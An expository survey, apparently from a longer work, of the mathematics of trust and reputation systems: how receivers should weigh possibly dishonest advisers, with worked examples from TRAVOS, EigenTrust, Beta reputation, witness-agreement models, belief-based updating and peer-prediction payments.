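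The advice changes when a receiver can use only a limited number of reports. The receiver should then choose the least suspicious advisers and, among equally suspicious ones, the newest. With six possible outcomes, the formula for the least leakage gives a minimum of 1.40 bits per report from an adviser who is honest with probability 0.8, compared with 0.22 bits from one who is honest with probability 0.4. Under the worst attack by independent liars, the receiver would need at least seven reports from advisers at 0.4 to learn as much as from one report at 0.8.

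Muller and colleagues also recommend tracking which advisers have dealt with a seller. Designers may also be able to make a system more robust by offering more options. For independent attackers with fixed strategies, the average honesty needed to prevent zero leakage falls as the number of options rises, as in the single-adviser model.

### Tests against existing rating systems

A buyer that knows p can work out what a report means under the worst attack and base its beliefs on that. In *Using Information Theory to Improve the Robustness of Trust Systems*, Wang and colleagues call this method induced trust computation. They compared it in simulations with BLADE and two other systems: TRAVOS, which judges advisers by the accuracy of their past reports, and MET, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to resist four common attacks. In each run they drew a seller's success rate at random, simulated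 its deals with an adviser, and gave each system the adviser's report. They scored the resulting beliefs by their average log loss.

The first comparison used the worst attacks, with 3 or 10 deals and p ranging from 0 to 1. Whenever p was above 1/(n + 1), the new method had a lower loss than the other three. Below that threshold, it treated the report as uninformative. For example, with three deals and p = 0.2, just under the threshold of 0.25, it gave all four outcomes equal probability. TRAVOS and MET gave too much weight to reports from advisers who were probably dishonest. Their losses rose at first as p increased from zero, and fell only when honest advisers became common enough to justify that weight.

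The new method was bound to win this comparison, because Wang and colleagues gave it the correct p and the attackers' strategy. In a second experiment, they tested it against strategies it had not been given. They generated 90 random strategies and mixed each with the worst attack in varying proportions, using 10 deals and p set to 0.3 or 0.7. The new method still came closest to the best possible beliefs.

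A buyer that wants to learn what the adviser saw can safely assume the worst. To do so, it gives the reported outcome a probability of p and divides the rest evenly among the others, so its average log loss depends only on how often the report is true. Honest advisers alone make the report true with probability p, and a strategic adviser can only add to that. So as long as p is above the threshold, no strategy can raise the buyer's loss above the worst-case figure. By assuming the worst, though, the buyer misses information when the lies follow a pattern. Against the adviser who turns the number round, it gains only 0.22 of the 1.61 bits available.

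In the third experiment, the new method used estimates of p from TRAVOS or MET, with 10 or 50 deals, and still had a lower loss than the system that supplied the estimate. This is better evidence of practical value, because no real buyer knows the true p. But the method's inventors ran these simulations, in which sellers had fixed success rates and advisers never made honest mistakes.

### When the receiver misjudges the adviser

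Like the credulous receiver in the earlier example, a buyer that is wrong about the adviser can do worse by listening. Suppose a buyer believes that an adviser who has seen five deals is honest with probability 0.4, when the true figure is 0.2. If the lies are evenly scattered, the buyer's average loss is 2.71 bits, compared with 2.58 if it ignores the report. Listening reduces this buyer's loss only if the adviser's true probability of honesty is above about 0.27. The case against blocking therefore depends on the receiver having a fairly accurate opinion of the adviser. A receiver that has good reason to distrust its own estimate may be right to block.

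Some receivers can improve their estimate with evidence from outside the reports. Gil (2024) describes a method for groups of robots that send their measurements to a central computer, which also receives noisy observations of how trustworthy each robot is. The method can produce resilient decisions even if malicious robots outnumber legitimate ones.

Another assumption is that attackers want to teach the receiver as little as possible, although most real deceivers want it to believe something in particular. Muller and colleagues accept this but defend the assumption as cautious, because an attacker with any other aim will leak at least as much information. However, *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2019) points out that leakage only sets an upper limit on accuracy, so a given system may make worse decisions under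 an attack that leaks more.

### Honest advisers who disagree

The same paper drops the assumption that honest advisers always agree about what they see. One honest user may call a website unsafe because it has too many advertisements, while another calls it safe because it contains no malware. Wang and colleagues describe these differences by the probability that an honest adviser gives each rating, conditional on what the receiver would have thought in the adviser's place.

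The threshold for zero leakage then rises. Each possible rating has a highest probability with which an honest adviser would give it under any of the possible truths. The strategic adviser can hide everything if p is at most 1 divided by the sum of these highest probabilities. The proof works as before, except that honest advisers now contribute at most p times the highest probability for a rating to that rating's overall probability.

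If there are three options and honest advisers always agree with the receiver, each figure is 1, the sum is 3 and the threshold is 0.333. In an example with slight differences of taste, the threshold is 0.346. In one with large differences, the three figures are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.556. A dishonest minority of 45% could then make the ratings worthless, whereas even a dishonest majority of 60% could not if honest advisers always agreed with the receiver. When honest ratings are unrelated to what the receiver would think, the threshold is 1 and the ratings are worthless even without attackers.

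Rating systems commonly handle differences of taste in two ways. One is to ask for separate ratings of each feature, such as a hotel's cleanliness and its location. Wang and colleagues find that this can make a system less robust. The other is to group advisers who behave alike, which increases the expected leakage whatever the attackers do. Wang and colleagues advise against excluding a group that seems dishonest except in extreme cases. Wang (2017) adds in her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Trust Systems*, that finer groups work better, the finest being one adviser per group. This supports keeping a separate record for each sender.

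### Decisions that hold against any strategy

A receiver often has to make a choice as well as form accurate beliefs, and it may not know how liars will behave. Wang, Muller and Sun (2024), in *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, look for rules that guarantee a high probability of choosing correctly whatever the attackers do. They assume that attackers know the rule and can coordinate their reports, that honest sources always name the correct option, and that the receiver knows each source's probability of being honest.

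Liars can imitate honest sources. Suppose two sources say A and a third says B. The first two may be honest and the third lying, or the other way round. No rule can be right in both cases, because the receiver hears the same reports in both. More generally, a rule can protect the receiver across a collection of cases only if every two cases share at least one honest source.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that takes every set of sources that could all be honest, given what they said, and follows the most probable set. If the sources' honesty is independent, no rule gives a better guarantee. If every source is also more likely than not to be honest, the rule amounts to a weighted vote in which a source that is honest with probability p has weight log(p/(1 − p)).

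The two methods differ when a source is probably dishonest. In the paper's example, three sources have honesty 0.65, 0.60 and 0.42. The weighted vote gives the third source a negative weight, so its support counts against an option. When the first two sources disagree between options A and B, the vote chooses the one the third source did not support, so a malicious third source that knows the rule can pick the winner. The vote is certain to be right only if the first two sources are both honest, which has a probability of 0.39. The proposed rule ignores the third source and follows the first whenever the first two disagree, so it is certain to be right if the first source is honest, which has a probability of 0.65.

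Ignoring a source is compatible with the advice against blocking because the two results rest on different assumptions about what the receiver knows. If the receiver knew that liars picked false options independently and at random, the second and third sources' agreement on A would narrowly outweigh the first source's B, and the third report would be worth having. But liars who know the rule can agree on A deliberately, so the receiver can't safely rely on their agreement. Discounting a suspicious source works best when the receiver can model its behaviour, though blocking it may be better if the receiver needs a guarantee against any behaviour.

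When one source's dishonesty makes another's more likely, as when one attacker controls several accounts, the proposed rule still offers a guarantee but may no longer be the best available. In one example it guarantees a correct choice with probability 0.5, while following one of the three sources guarantees 0.6. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for large numbers of sources. They take the probabilities of honesty as given and leave open how a receiver should estimate them.

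## Discounting a message and revising the sender's reputation

A receiver uses a message to revise its beliefs about both the claim and the sender. The sender's apparent honesty determines how far the receiver should move towards the claim, and the claim's plausibility affects how honest the sender then seems.

### Keeping a record

Jøsang and Ismail's Beta reputation system uses about the simplest record a receiver can keep: a count of the sender's honest messages and a count of its dishonest ones. A sender with 8 honest and 2 dishonest messages has an expected honesty of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75.

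ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the Beta model assumes the sender's behaviour is fixed, with the same unknown rate governing every message. Jøsang and Ismail allow for change with a forgetting factor f between 0 and 1. The receiver multiplies both counts by f before it adds each new message, so it forgets nothing when f = 1 and keeps only the latest message when f = 0.

With f = 0.9, the order of the ten messages matters. The sender's expected honesty is 0.79 if the two lies came first and 0.66 if they came last. This f also limits the sum of the two counts to 1/(1 − f) = 10. As a result, expected honesty cannot rise above 0.92 even for a sender who has never lied, and a longer record eventually stops making the receiver surer. A receiver that expects senders to change quickly needs a low f, which leaves it with little evidence about any of them.

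### Two updates from one message

Suppose the sender with the 8 : 2 record asserts a claim that the receiver gives a probability of 0.30. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an honest message is always correct. The receiver still needs to know what the sender does when it is dishonest. Let t be the probability that a dishonest message asserts the claim if the claim is true, and s the probability that it does so if the claim is false. If m is the sender's expected honesty, the assertion multiplies the odds of the claim by

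[m + (1 − m)t] / [(1 − m)s].

A claim asserted in an honest message must be true, but one asserted in a dishonest message may be true or false.

If dishonest messages assert the claim whether or not it is true, t and s are both 1 and the factor is 1/0.25 = 4. The odds go from 3 : 7 to 12 : 7, a probability of 0.63. If dishonest messages always invert the truth, t is 0, s is 1 and the factor is 3, which gives a probability of 0.56.

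The receiver can use the same quantities to calculate the probability that this message was honest. If dishonest messages always assert the claim, the probability of an honest assertion was 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225 and that of a dishonest one was 0.25. The message was therefore honest with probability 0.225/0.475 = 0.47. The receiver adds 0.47 to the sender's honest count and 0.53 to the dishonest count, which lowers the sender's expected honesty to 9.47/13, or 0.73.

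| What a dishonest message does | Belief in the claim | Expected honesty | Expected honesty if the claim later proves true | Expected honesty if it proves false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asserts the claim | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Asserts or denies it by a coin toss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| States the opposite of the truth | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Always denies the claim | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 | cannot happen |

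The sender has the same reputation in every row, yet the receiver's final belief should range from 0.56 to 1. In the last row, the sender speaks against their own interest. If a dishonest sender would never have made this assertion, it must be honest.

The correct update after a later check on the claim also differs between rows. A receiver that counts true statements would add one to the honest count when the claim proves true, and raise the sender's expected honesty to 0.77. That is correct if dishonest messages invert the truth. But if dishonest senders assert the claim whatever the facts, honest and dishonest senders would both have asserted a true claim, so its truth does not help to tell them apart, and the sender's expected honesty returns to 0.75.

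Counting can therefore give a good reputation to a sender who provides no information. Suppose 80% of a shop's products are good and the owner's friend praises all of them. Checks will show that the friend is right 80% of the time. A receiver that treats this as a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 will raise a praised product's probability of being good from 0.80 to 0.94, when it should stay at 0.80.

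A biased source can even lead a receiver to update in the wrong direction. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people saw whether each of five experts at a news station endorsed a blue or a green policy, then judged which policy was better. At one station, each expert endorsed blue with probability 0.9 when blue was better and 0.5 when green was better. These experts are right 70% of the time on average. A receiver that knows only this average and sees three endorsements for blue and two for green will give blue a probability of 0.70. But if blue were better, a station this biased would usually give it more than three endorsements. The correct likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.5)³ × (0.1/0.5)² = 0.23, so the probability that blue is better is only 0.19.

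A receiver can store separate rates for true and false claims, as Schulz and colleagues' Bayesian model does, but it then has to learn both rates from the same record.

Fractional counts also understate the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's honesty. Before the assertion in the table's first row, the standard deviation of the receiver's belief about that honesty was 0.120. Adding 0.47 and 0.53 to the counts lowers it to 0.119, as if the receiver had learned something definite. The exact belief, a mixture of two curves, has a standard deviation of 0.124, so the receiver should be slightly less sure of the sender than before.

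### What counts as evidence about a sender

Checked outcomes are the most direct evidence of a sender's reliability. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, give the example of a pregnancy test, whose results anyone can compare with what happens later. They also note that this method treats the final outcome as certain, although the receiver has to learn the outcome from some source too. In practice the outcome is often far more certain than the report, which is enough for the method to work.

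Schulz and colleagues' experiments suggest how much clear outcomes help. In the first, 123 American adults saw 28 rounds from each of four stations and learned the right answer after every round. One station's experts were wrong three times in four. By the end of its 28 rounds, participants had learned to reverse its advice and were almost as accurate as with a station whose experts were right three times in four.

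In the second experiment, 111 people saw only the endorsements of another panel, whose members were each right three-quarters of the time. They did worse than chance with the contrary station for the first half of its block. By the end they were mostly ignoring it, though they could have done better by reversing its messages. They also largely failed to notice the blue bias, which even people with full feedback often missed.

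How much a checked outcome should count depends on what was at stake. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction, so that trivial deals cannot dominate a rating. Suppose a seller completes 20 sales of 10 euros honestly and then cheats a buyer of 1,000 euros. The seller's expected honesty is 0.91 if each sale counts once, but 0.21 if each 100 euros counts as one observation. The weighted figure is a better warning to the next buyer with 1,000 euros to spend, but it counts one fraud as ten independent frauds, which makes the receiver too confident in the estimate.

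How much a true message should improve its sender's reputation depends mainly on whether a dishonest sender would have gained by lying. If a dishonest sender would also have told the truth, the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the reputation unchanged. Pujol's letter about the convoy was such a message.

Signs of lying can help receivers judge a message before any outcome is known. In *Reputation Communication from an Information Perspective*, simulated agents give themselves away in 10% of their lies, which Enßlin and colleagues call blushing. A blush proves that the message is a lie, but the absence of one only raises the probability that a message is honest from 0.75 to 0.77 for a sender with an honesty of 0.75. The simulations also include practised liars who never blush. Receivers assume that everyone blushes equally often, so they treat the absence of a blush as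 slight evidence of honesty even from these agents.

The agents treat confessions as signs of truth, since a sender gains nothing by admitting to dishonesty. Their surprise test is useful when the receiver has no other evidence, but it makes the receiver's own opinion the standard for judging others.

### When witnesses agree

Agreement between two sources can raise a receiver's trust in both before it has checked either. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a witness is either reliable, and always reports the truth, or unreliable, and affirms the claim with probability a whether or not the claim is true. The receiver assigns probability h to the claim and probability r to each witness being reliable.

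After one witness affirms the claim, the probability that this witness is reliable is

rh / [rh + a(1 − r)].

This is higher than r only if h is greater than a. A single report therefore improves a witness's reputation only if the receiver already gave the claim a higher probability than the chance that a random answerer would affirm it.

Suppose h is 0.3, and a and r are both 0.5. One affirmation raises the claim's probability from 0.30 to 0.56 but lowers trust in the witness from 0.50 to 0.38. If a second witness independently affirms the claim, its probability rises to 0.79 and trust in each witness rises to 0.53. A third affirmation raises them to 0.92 and 0.61. The later witnesses restore trust in the first by making the claim more probable. However many witnesses agree, though, trust in each cannot exceed 0.67, because a witness who answers at random will affirm a true claim half the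 time.

Agreement is much stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two unreliable sources would rarely pick the same wrong one by chance. Suppose a crime has 100 equally likely suspects, and an unreliable witness picks one at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.51 and trust in the witness stays at 0.50. If a second witness independently names Smith, the probability of guilt rises to 0.99 and trust in each witness to 0.98.

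Unreliable witnesses might easily have a reason to accuse the same person. If every unreliable witness has a grudge against Smith and would accuse him whether or not he was guilty, the same two accusations raise the probability of his guilt from 0.01 to only 0.04, and trust in each witness falls to 0.02. This can happen even if the witnesses have never met or copied each other. So a receiver has to ask whether two senders would have had the same reason to lie, as well as whether they have been in contact.

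The unreliable witness in Bovens and Hartmann's model has no reason to deceive, so the model suits ignorance better than deception. The model also assumes that a reliable witness never makes errors. If a witness affirms a claim and later denies it, the receiver concludes that the witness is unreliable and returns to its original belief.

### Judging a source by one's own opinion

A receiver often has no outcome or second witness to check a claim against, but it can use its own opinion of the claim to judge the source. Von Sydow and colleagues call this belief-based updating. In their example, someone who says that the Earth is flat makes a listener very slightly more inclined to believe it, and also makes the listener think less of the speaker. Experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) support the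 idea that people do something like this.

The philosopher Erik Olsson built a model of it in 2011 and used it to simulate groups of communicating agents. The receiver's opinion of a source is a curve over its reliability x, which runs from 0 for a source that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. When the source asserts a claim that the receiver gives a probability b, the receiver multiplies the height of the curve at each x by

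xb + (1 − x)(1 − b)

and rescales it. It also updates its belief in the claim by Bayes' rule, using the average of the old curve as the source's reliability. This is the same calculation as in the third row of the earlier table, where dishonest messages state the opposite of the truth.

A source gains trust by agreeing with the receiver. If b is above 0.5, the multiplier is larger for more reliable sources, so trust rises, and if b is below 0.5, trust falls.

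Over several messages, this can make two receivers' views diverge. Suppose both start with the same mild trust in a source, represented by a Beta curve with an average reliability of 0.67, which is equivalent to one correct report on record. The first receiver is undecided about a claim, and the second gives it a probability of 0.10. The source asserts the claim four times, each time based on a new observation.

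| Messages heard | Undecided receiver's belief | Its trust in the source | Doubtful receiver's belief | Its trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The doubtful receiver moves towards the claim at first. After two messages, however, its trust has fallen below 0.5, so it thinks the source is wrong more often than right and takes each further assertion as evidence that the claim is false. The undecided receiver comes to trust the source more because the source's messages agree with a belief that the source itself supplied.

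Neither result is what Bayes' rule requires if a receiver considers the four messages together. The two main explanations for the messages are that the claim is true and the source is good, or that the claim is false and the source is bad. Averaged over the starting curve, the probability of n assertions in a row is n + 1 times as high if the claim is true as if it is false. Four messages should therefore multiply each receiver's odds by 5, which raises the undecided receiver's probability to 0.83 and the doubtful one's to 0.36.

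The step-by-step method goes wrong because it stores belief and trust separately. After the first message the two are linked, since the source can be good only if the claim is likely to be true. A receiver that ignores this link uses its belief to revise its trust, then uses the revised trust to revise its belief, as though each were new evidence about the other. Von Sydow and colleagues therefore describe Olsson's agents as naive Bayesians and treat the method as a rule of thumb whose value must be established by simulation.

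The exact method requires the receiver to remember every report about a claim and recompute its beliefs each time another report arrives. Few agents could do this for everything they hear.

### When the method improves accuracy

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations of otherwise optimal agents to compare ways of estimating the quality of evidence. In one comparison, isolated agents received ten reports from a source of unknown reliability. Some revised their trust in the source by Olsson's method, while others kept it fixed at 0.66. The two groups ended with similar accuracy, but the agents that revised their trust did slightly worse when the source was right much more than half the time.

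Both groups failed when the source was usually wrong. Olsson's model can represent a source that always inverts the truth, but an agent with no other information cannot detect one. A source that keeps denying a true claim sends the same reports as a truthful source would if the claim were false. The agent starts out trusting the source a little, and the consistency of the reports increases that trust.

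The agents did better when they knew beforehand how often claims of this kind were true. Those that revised their trust then had an advantage over those that kept it fixed, and their estimates of the source also improved, though errors remained large in many of the conditions that Hahn and colleagues tested. Merdes (2018) sums up the results similarly in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the published code for a model of this strategy, noting that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough. A receiver can reasonably use its own beliefs to judge a source in a field it knows well, but they are a poor test in a field it knows little about, where it most needs the source.

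Von Sydow and colleagues then put 50 such agents in a network. Each agent sometimes received evidence from the world and, once it was confident enough, sometimes told its neighbours its view. The claim they were judging was always true. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for 50 steps at each of several levels of reliability, and compared agents that revised their trust with agents that didn't, with and without communication.

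When the evidence was right 66% of the time, communicating agents that revised their trust at first approached the truth fastest. After about 20 steps they were well ahead of communicating agents with fixed trust, which were in turn well ahead of isolated agents. Later the agents with fixed trust overtook those that revised it. In some runs, the agents that revised their trust had split into two camps with opposite beliefs, and each camp had come to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view. Nothing in the model gave the agents a motive to keep their opinions. These splits did not occur when the evidence was right 90% of the time.

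Von Sydow and colleagues expect isolated agents with fixed trust to overtake everyone eventually, because their evidence is right more often than not and no feedback distorts it. This follows from theory, but they did not run the simulation long enough to observe it. Becoming confident early still has some value, since an agent that is soon convinced there is a tiger in the forest can leave sooner. The researchers could not fully agree on whether this benefit is worth the risk of a permanent split.

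### Whether polarisation can be rational

Two receivers can reasonably disagree after hearing the same message. Suppose both are undecided about a claim, but one thinks the sender is right 75% of the time and the other thinks 25%. When the sender asserts the claim, the first should consider the claim 75% likely and the second should consider it 25% likely. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and they disagree only because they had different opinions of the sender beforehand.

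This defence does not apply to the two receivers in the table, who began with the same opinion of the source. If two receivers start with the same opinion of every source, and that opinion does not depend on whether the claim is true, any set of messages should multiply their odds on the claim by the same number, however far apart those odds start. They can end up disagreeing about the claim and about the sources, but if they reason correctly, the same messages cannot make one more confident in the claim and the other less. When Olsson's agents move in opposite directions, it is because of the shortcut in their reasoning.

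*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) makes a stronger case for rational disagreement, because its agents are fully Bayesian and start with the same beliefs. They hear about the world through a chain of other people and don't know how much the messages have changed on the way. With almost any initial beliefs, an agent far enough from the original sources cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effects of the truth. Such agents can reach different conclusions.

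More messages may not help a receiver decide whether a claim is true. Suppose that witnesses say yes 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, and that gossip may turn some of the noes into yeses. A receiver who hears yes 70% of the time cannot tell whether the claim is true and gossip changed nothing, or the claim is false and gossip changed four noes in every seven. Both explanations predict the same messages, so a thousand more will not change the receiver's odds between them.

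Distrust may also explain some behaviour that looks like bias. Noor and Yang analyse how a wary Bayesian, like the one who allowed for the email scammer, could show confirmatory bias and conservatism (updating too little). But almost any reaction to a message is reasonable under some theory of the sender, so this explanation is persuasive only if there is separate evidence that the agent holds such a theory.

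Rational disagreement leaves at least one side with a mistaken belief, but it may be less harmful than agreement on the wrong answer. *Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) simulates 400 agents in two communities, who repeatedly choose between options while learning whom to believe. The average regret, or payoff lost by not always choosing the best option, was 450 under settings where both communities settled on the best option, 5,998 where they stayed divided, and 11,988 where both settled on an inferior option. The scenarios are illustrations with hand-picked settings, so they do not show how often each outcome would occur.

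The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that temporary disagreement can help a group by keeping neglected options under investigation. Von Sydow and colleagues reply that his agents choose what to investigate, whereas theirs mostly receive whatever evidence comes, and that the splits in their simulations usually last. A group gains little from a dissenting camp if the other members have learned to treat everything it reports as evidence of the opposite.

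## Learning reputations from other agents

A receiver can judge a sender from its own records only if it has dealt with that sender often enough, which is rare in a large community. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has checked 100 messages from randomly chosen senders. Each receiver then has an average of 0.1 checked messages per sender, while the whole community has 100. A receiver could learn about senders it has never met by asking other agents what they remember.

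But an adviser's report about a sender may also be deceptive, because the adviser may want to help a partner or harm a rival. The receiver could ask another agent whether the adviser is honest, but that agent may be lying too. The news site Slashdot tried a version of this by having some users rate the ratings that moderators gave to comments. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, object that this only moves the problem up one level.

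A receiver that learns reputations from other agents has to stop this regress somewhere. It can rely on outcomes it has seen for itself, on a few agents that everyone trusts from the start, or on payments that make honest reporting worthwhile.

### Checking advisers against outcomes

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes a system for software agents that hire one another. A buyer first uses its own dealings with a seller to estimate the seller's success rate, which it represents as a Beta distribution. It then calculates the probability that the true rate is within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.2, this probability is 0.40 before any dealings and 0.72 after three good ones and one bad. If the probability is below the buyer's chosen minimum, the buyer asks advisers for their own counts of good and bad dealings with the seller.

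If advisers were always truthful and sellers treated everyone alike, the buyer could add these counts to its own. But a lying adviser could dominate the total by inventing a long record. In one of the paper's examples, about 800 dealings give a seller an expected success rate of 0.66. A single claim of about 10,000 dealings, half of them bad, lowers this to 0.51.

TRAVOS therefore estimates how accurate the adviser's similar reports have been. It divides the range of success rates into five equal bins. A report of eight good dealings and two bad ones has a mean of 0.75, which falls in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. The buyer looks up the earlier times when this adviser gave a report in the same bin and the buyer then dealt with the seller. It constructs a Beta curve from the outcomes of those dealings. The adviser's accuracy, ρ, is the share of the area under this curve inside the bin.

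The buyer then moves the report towards a flat curve, which represents no information and has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ(reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ(reported standard deviation − 0.289).

Finally, it converts the adjusted curve back into counts and adds them to its own. The table shows how much weight a report of eight good dealings and two bad ones carries when it comes from each of three advisers.

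| Buyer's dealings after similar reports | Accuracy (ρ) | Good dealings added | Bad dealings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 went well | 0.54 | 2.15 | 0.81 |
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 3 of 10 went well | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Advisers gain little by exaggerating. If the first adviser claimed 800 good dealings and 200 bad ones, the buyer would add the equivalent of fewer than nine dealings.

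TRAVOS ultimately relies on the buyer's own dealings to judge advisers, so it still needs some direct experience. But it uses that experience more efficiently, because ten dealings that test an adviser help the buyer judge every seller the adviser knows. However, the method wastes some information because it ignores consistent liars instead of reversing their reports.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 advisers and 101 sellers, whose success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Some advisers were accurate, some added random errors, and some lied by reporting one minus a seller's rate, so that 0.9 became 0.1. A buyer that had never dealt with the sellers estimated each one's rate from the advice. They averaged its errors over 50 runs and compared them with those of an extended Beta reputation system, which ignores opinions far from the average. They also included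 a buyer that always guessed 0.5, which is wrong by 0.25 on average.

When half the advisers lied, both systems did better than guessing. TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the Beta system and improved as the buyer gained experience of the advisers. When all 20 lied, both systems did worse than guessing, though TRAVOS did less badly. The Beta system did slightly better when every adviser made random errors and the buyer had fewer than ten past interactions with each. The researchers think this was because the errors cancelled out on average.

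In another test, the buyer also had its own dealings with the sellers. When half the advisers lied and the buyer had only 10 past interactions with each adviser, listening to them temporarily made its estimates worse than relying on its own dealings. With 20 interactions per adviser, this problem disappeared.

### Weighting each opinion by its holder's standing

EigenTrust gives every agent a single public score. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where members, called peers, download files from strangers and sometimes receive fakes. A peer's score depends on the other peers' opinions of it, each weighted by the score of the peer that holds it.

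Each peer first subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so that its opinions add up to 1. Let cⱼᵢ be peer j's opinion of peer i, and tᵢ be peer i's score. The algorithm repeatedly calculates

new tᵢ = (1 − a) Σⱼ cⱼᵢ tⱼ + a pᵢ

until the scores stop changing. Here p divides a fixed amount of trust among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and a is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets how much this initial trust counts. The final scores are the shares of time that a wanderer would spend at each peer if it followed the peers' opinions from one to the next, but jumped to a pre-trusted peer with probability a at each step.

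For example, take three peers, A, B and C, with A pre-trusted and a = 0.2. A has had eight more good downloads than bad ones from B, and two more from C, so it gives B 0.8 and C 0.2. B has had good files from A but mostly bad ones from C, so it gives A 1 and C 0. C gives A and B 0.5 each. If all three start with a score of 1/3, B's score after one round is (1 − 0.2) × (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.347.

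| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.347 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.405 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.367 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.534 | 0.380 | 0.086 |
| 20 | 0.536 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

By round 20 the scores have settled to three decimal places. C's good opinion now adds only 0.034 to B's score, while A's adds 0.343. Scores can settle faster in larger networks, and in a simulated network of 1,000 peers they did so in fewer than ten rounds.

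The pre-trusted peers prevent a group of liars from keeping their reputations by praising each other. Suppose B and C vouch only for each other, and A has received only bad files from both. A has no positive opinions, so the algorithm makes it trust the pre-trusted peers, and A is the only one here. Without the constant a, B and C would keep the two-thirds of the trust they started with. With a = 0.2, they lose a fifth of their remaining trust every round, so it shrinks towards zero.

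But if B sends A one good file, B receives all of A's trust, because A's opinions must add up to 1. B and C then end up with 80% of the total. In a larger network, A would usually divide its trust among other good peers too. Even so, the scores are only relative. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two equally rated peers may both be excellent or both mediocre, and that a peer's opinions do not distinguish a stranger from a known cheat. The algorithm also depends on the choice of pre-trusted peers, because it cannot detect that one of them belongs to a group of liars.

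In the main EigenTrust simulations, 60 ordinary good peers and three pre-trusted ones shared a network with attackers who supplied only fake files and vouched for one another. When attackers made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Good peers supplied fake files by mistake 5% of the time, so EigenTrust removed most of the harm the attackers did.

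Attackers did better when they supplied some genuine files. In a network with 53 good peers, 20 attackers did the most damage when half their files were genuine, and 28% of downloads were then fake. In another test, some attackers acted as spies, supplying only genuine files and giving all their trust to partners who supplied only fakes. The spies and their partners had to upload about 400 genuine files to spread 5,000 fakes, whereas attackers who each supplied both kinds needed more than 1,000 genuine files to spread as many. The comparison is not exact, because the spies' network had 40 attackers and 63 good peers.

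The spies exploit EigenTrust's assumption that a peer who supplies good files will also give honest opinions of others. A sender can likewise report truthfully about the world while lying about how reliable its friends are. TRAVOS would be harder to fool in this way, because it tests an adviser's opinions directly.

### Paying for reports that nobody can check

TRAVOS needs outcomes, but sometimes a receiver cannot observe any. For example, only a product's owners may know how often it breaks down. Miller and colleagues propose peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how well her report predicts another rater's.

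Simply paying raters to agree would not work. In one example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A buyer who has a bad experience should think the quality is probably low, but there is still a 0.536 chance that another buyer's experience was good, so if she is paid for agreeing, she will report a good experience.

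In peer prediction, a central office that knows these probabilities uses her report to forecast the other rater's. The forecast probability of a "good" report from the other rater is 0.712 if she reports a good experience and 0.536 if she reports a bad one. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability forecast for the report the other rater then makes. These scores are negative, but the office can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive.

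Suppose the other rater is honest. If the buyer honestly reports her bad experience, her expected score is

0.536 ln 0.536 + 0.464 ln 0.464 = −0.69.

If she claims a good experience, it is

0.536 ln 0.712 + 0.464 ln 0.288 = −0.76.

After a good experience, a rater earns −0.60 on average if she reports honestly and −0.67 if she lies. When she is honest, the office uses her own forecast, which she expects to get the best log score. So if everyone else is honest, each rater does best by being honest, which makes honesty an equilibrium.

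Unfortunately, in other equilibria the reports contain no information. If all raters always say "good", each scores ln 0.712 = −0.34. A rater who said "bad" instead would score ln 0.536 = −0.62, so nobody gains by changing. Raters also score higher in this equilibrium than when they are honest, when their average is −0.63. Always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, though each rater scores only −0.77. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude to raise their scores.

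They also show how the office can balance its budget by charging each rater for another's score. All the payments then cancel out, which removes the extra profit from always saying "good". But honest raters also break even on average, even though they have to take the trouble to try the product.

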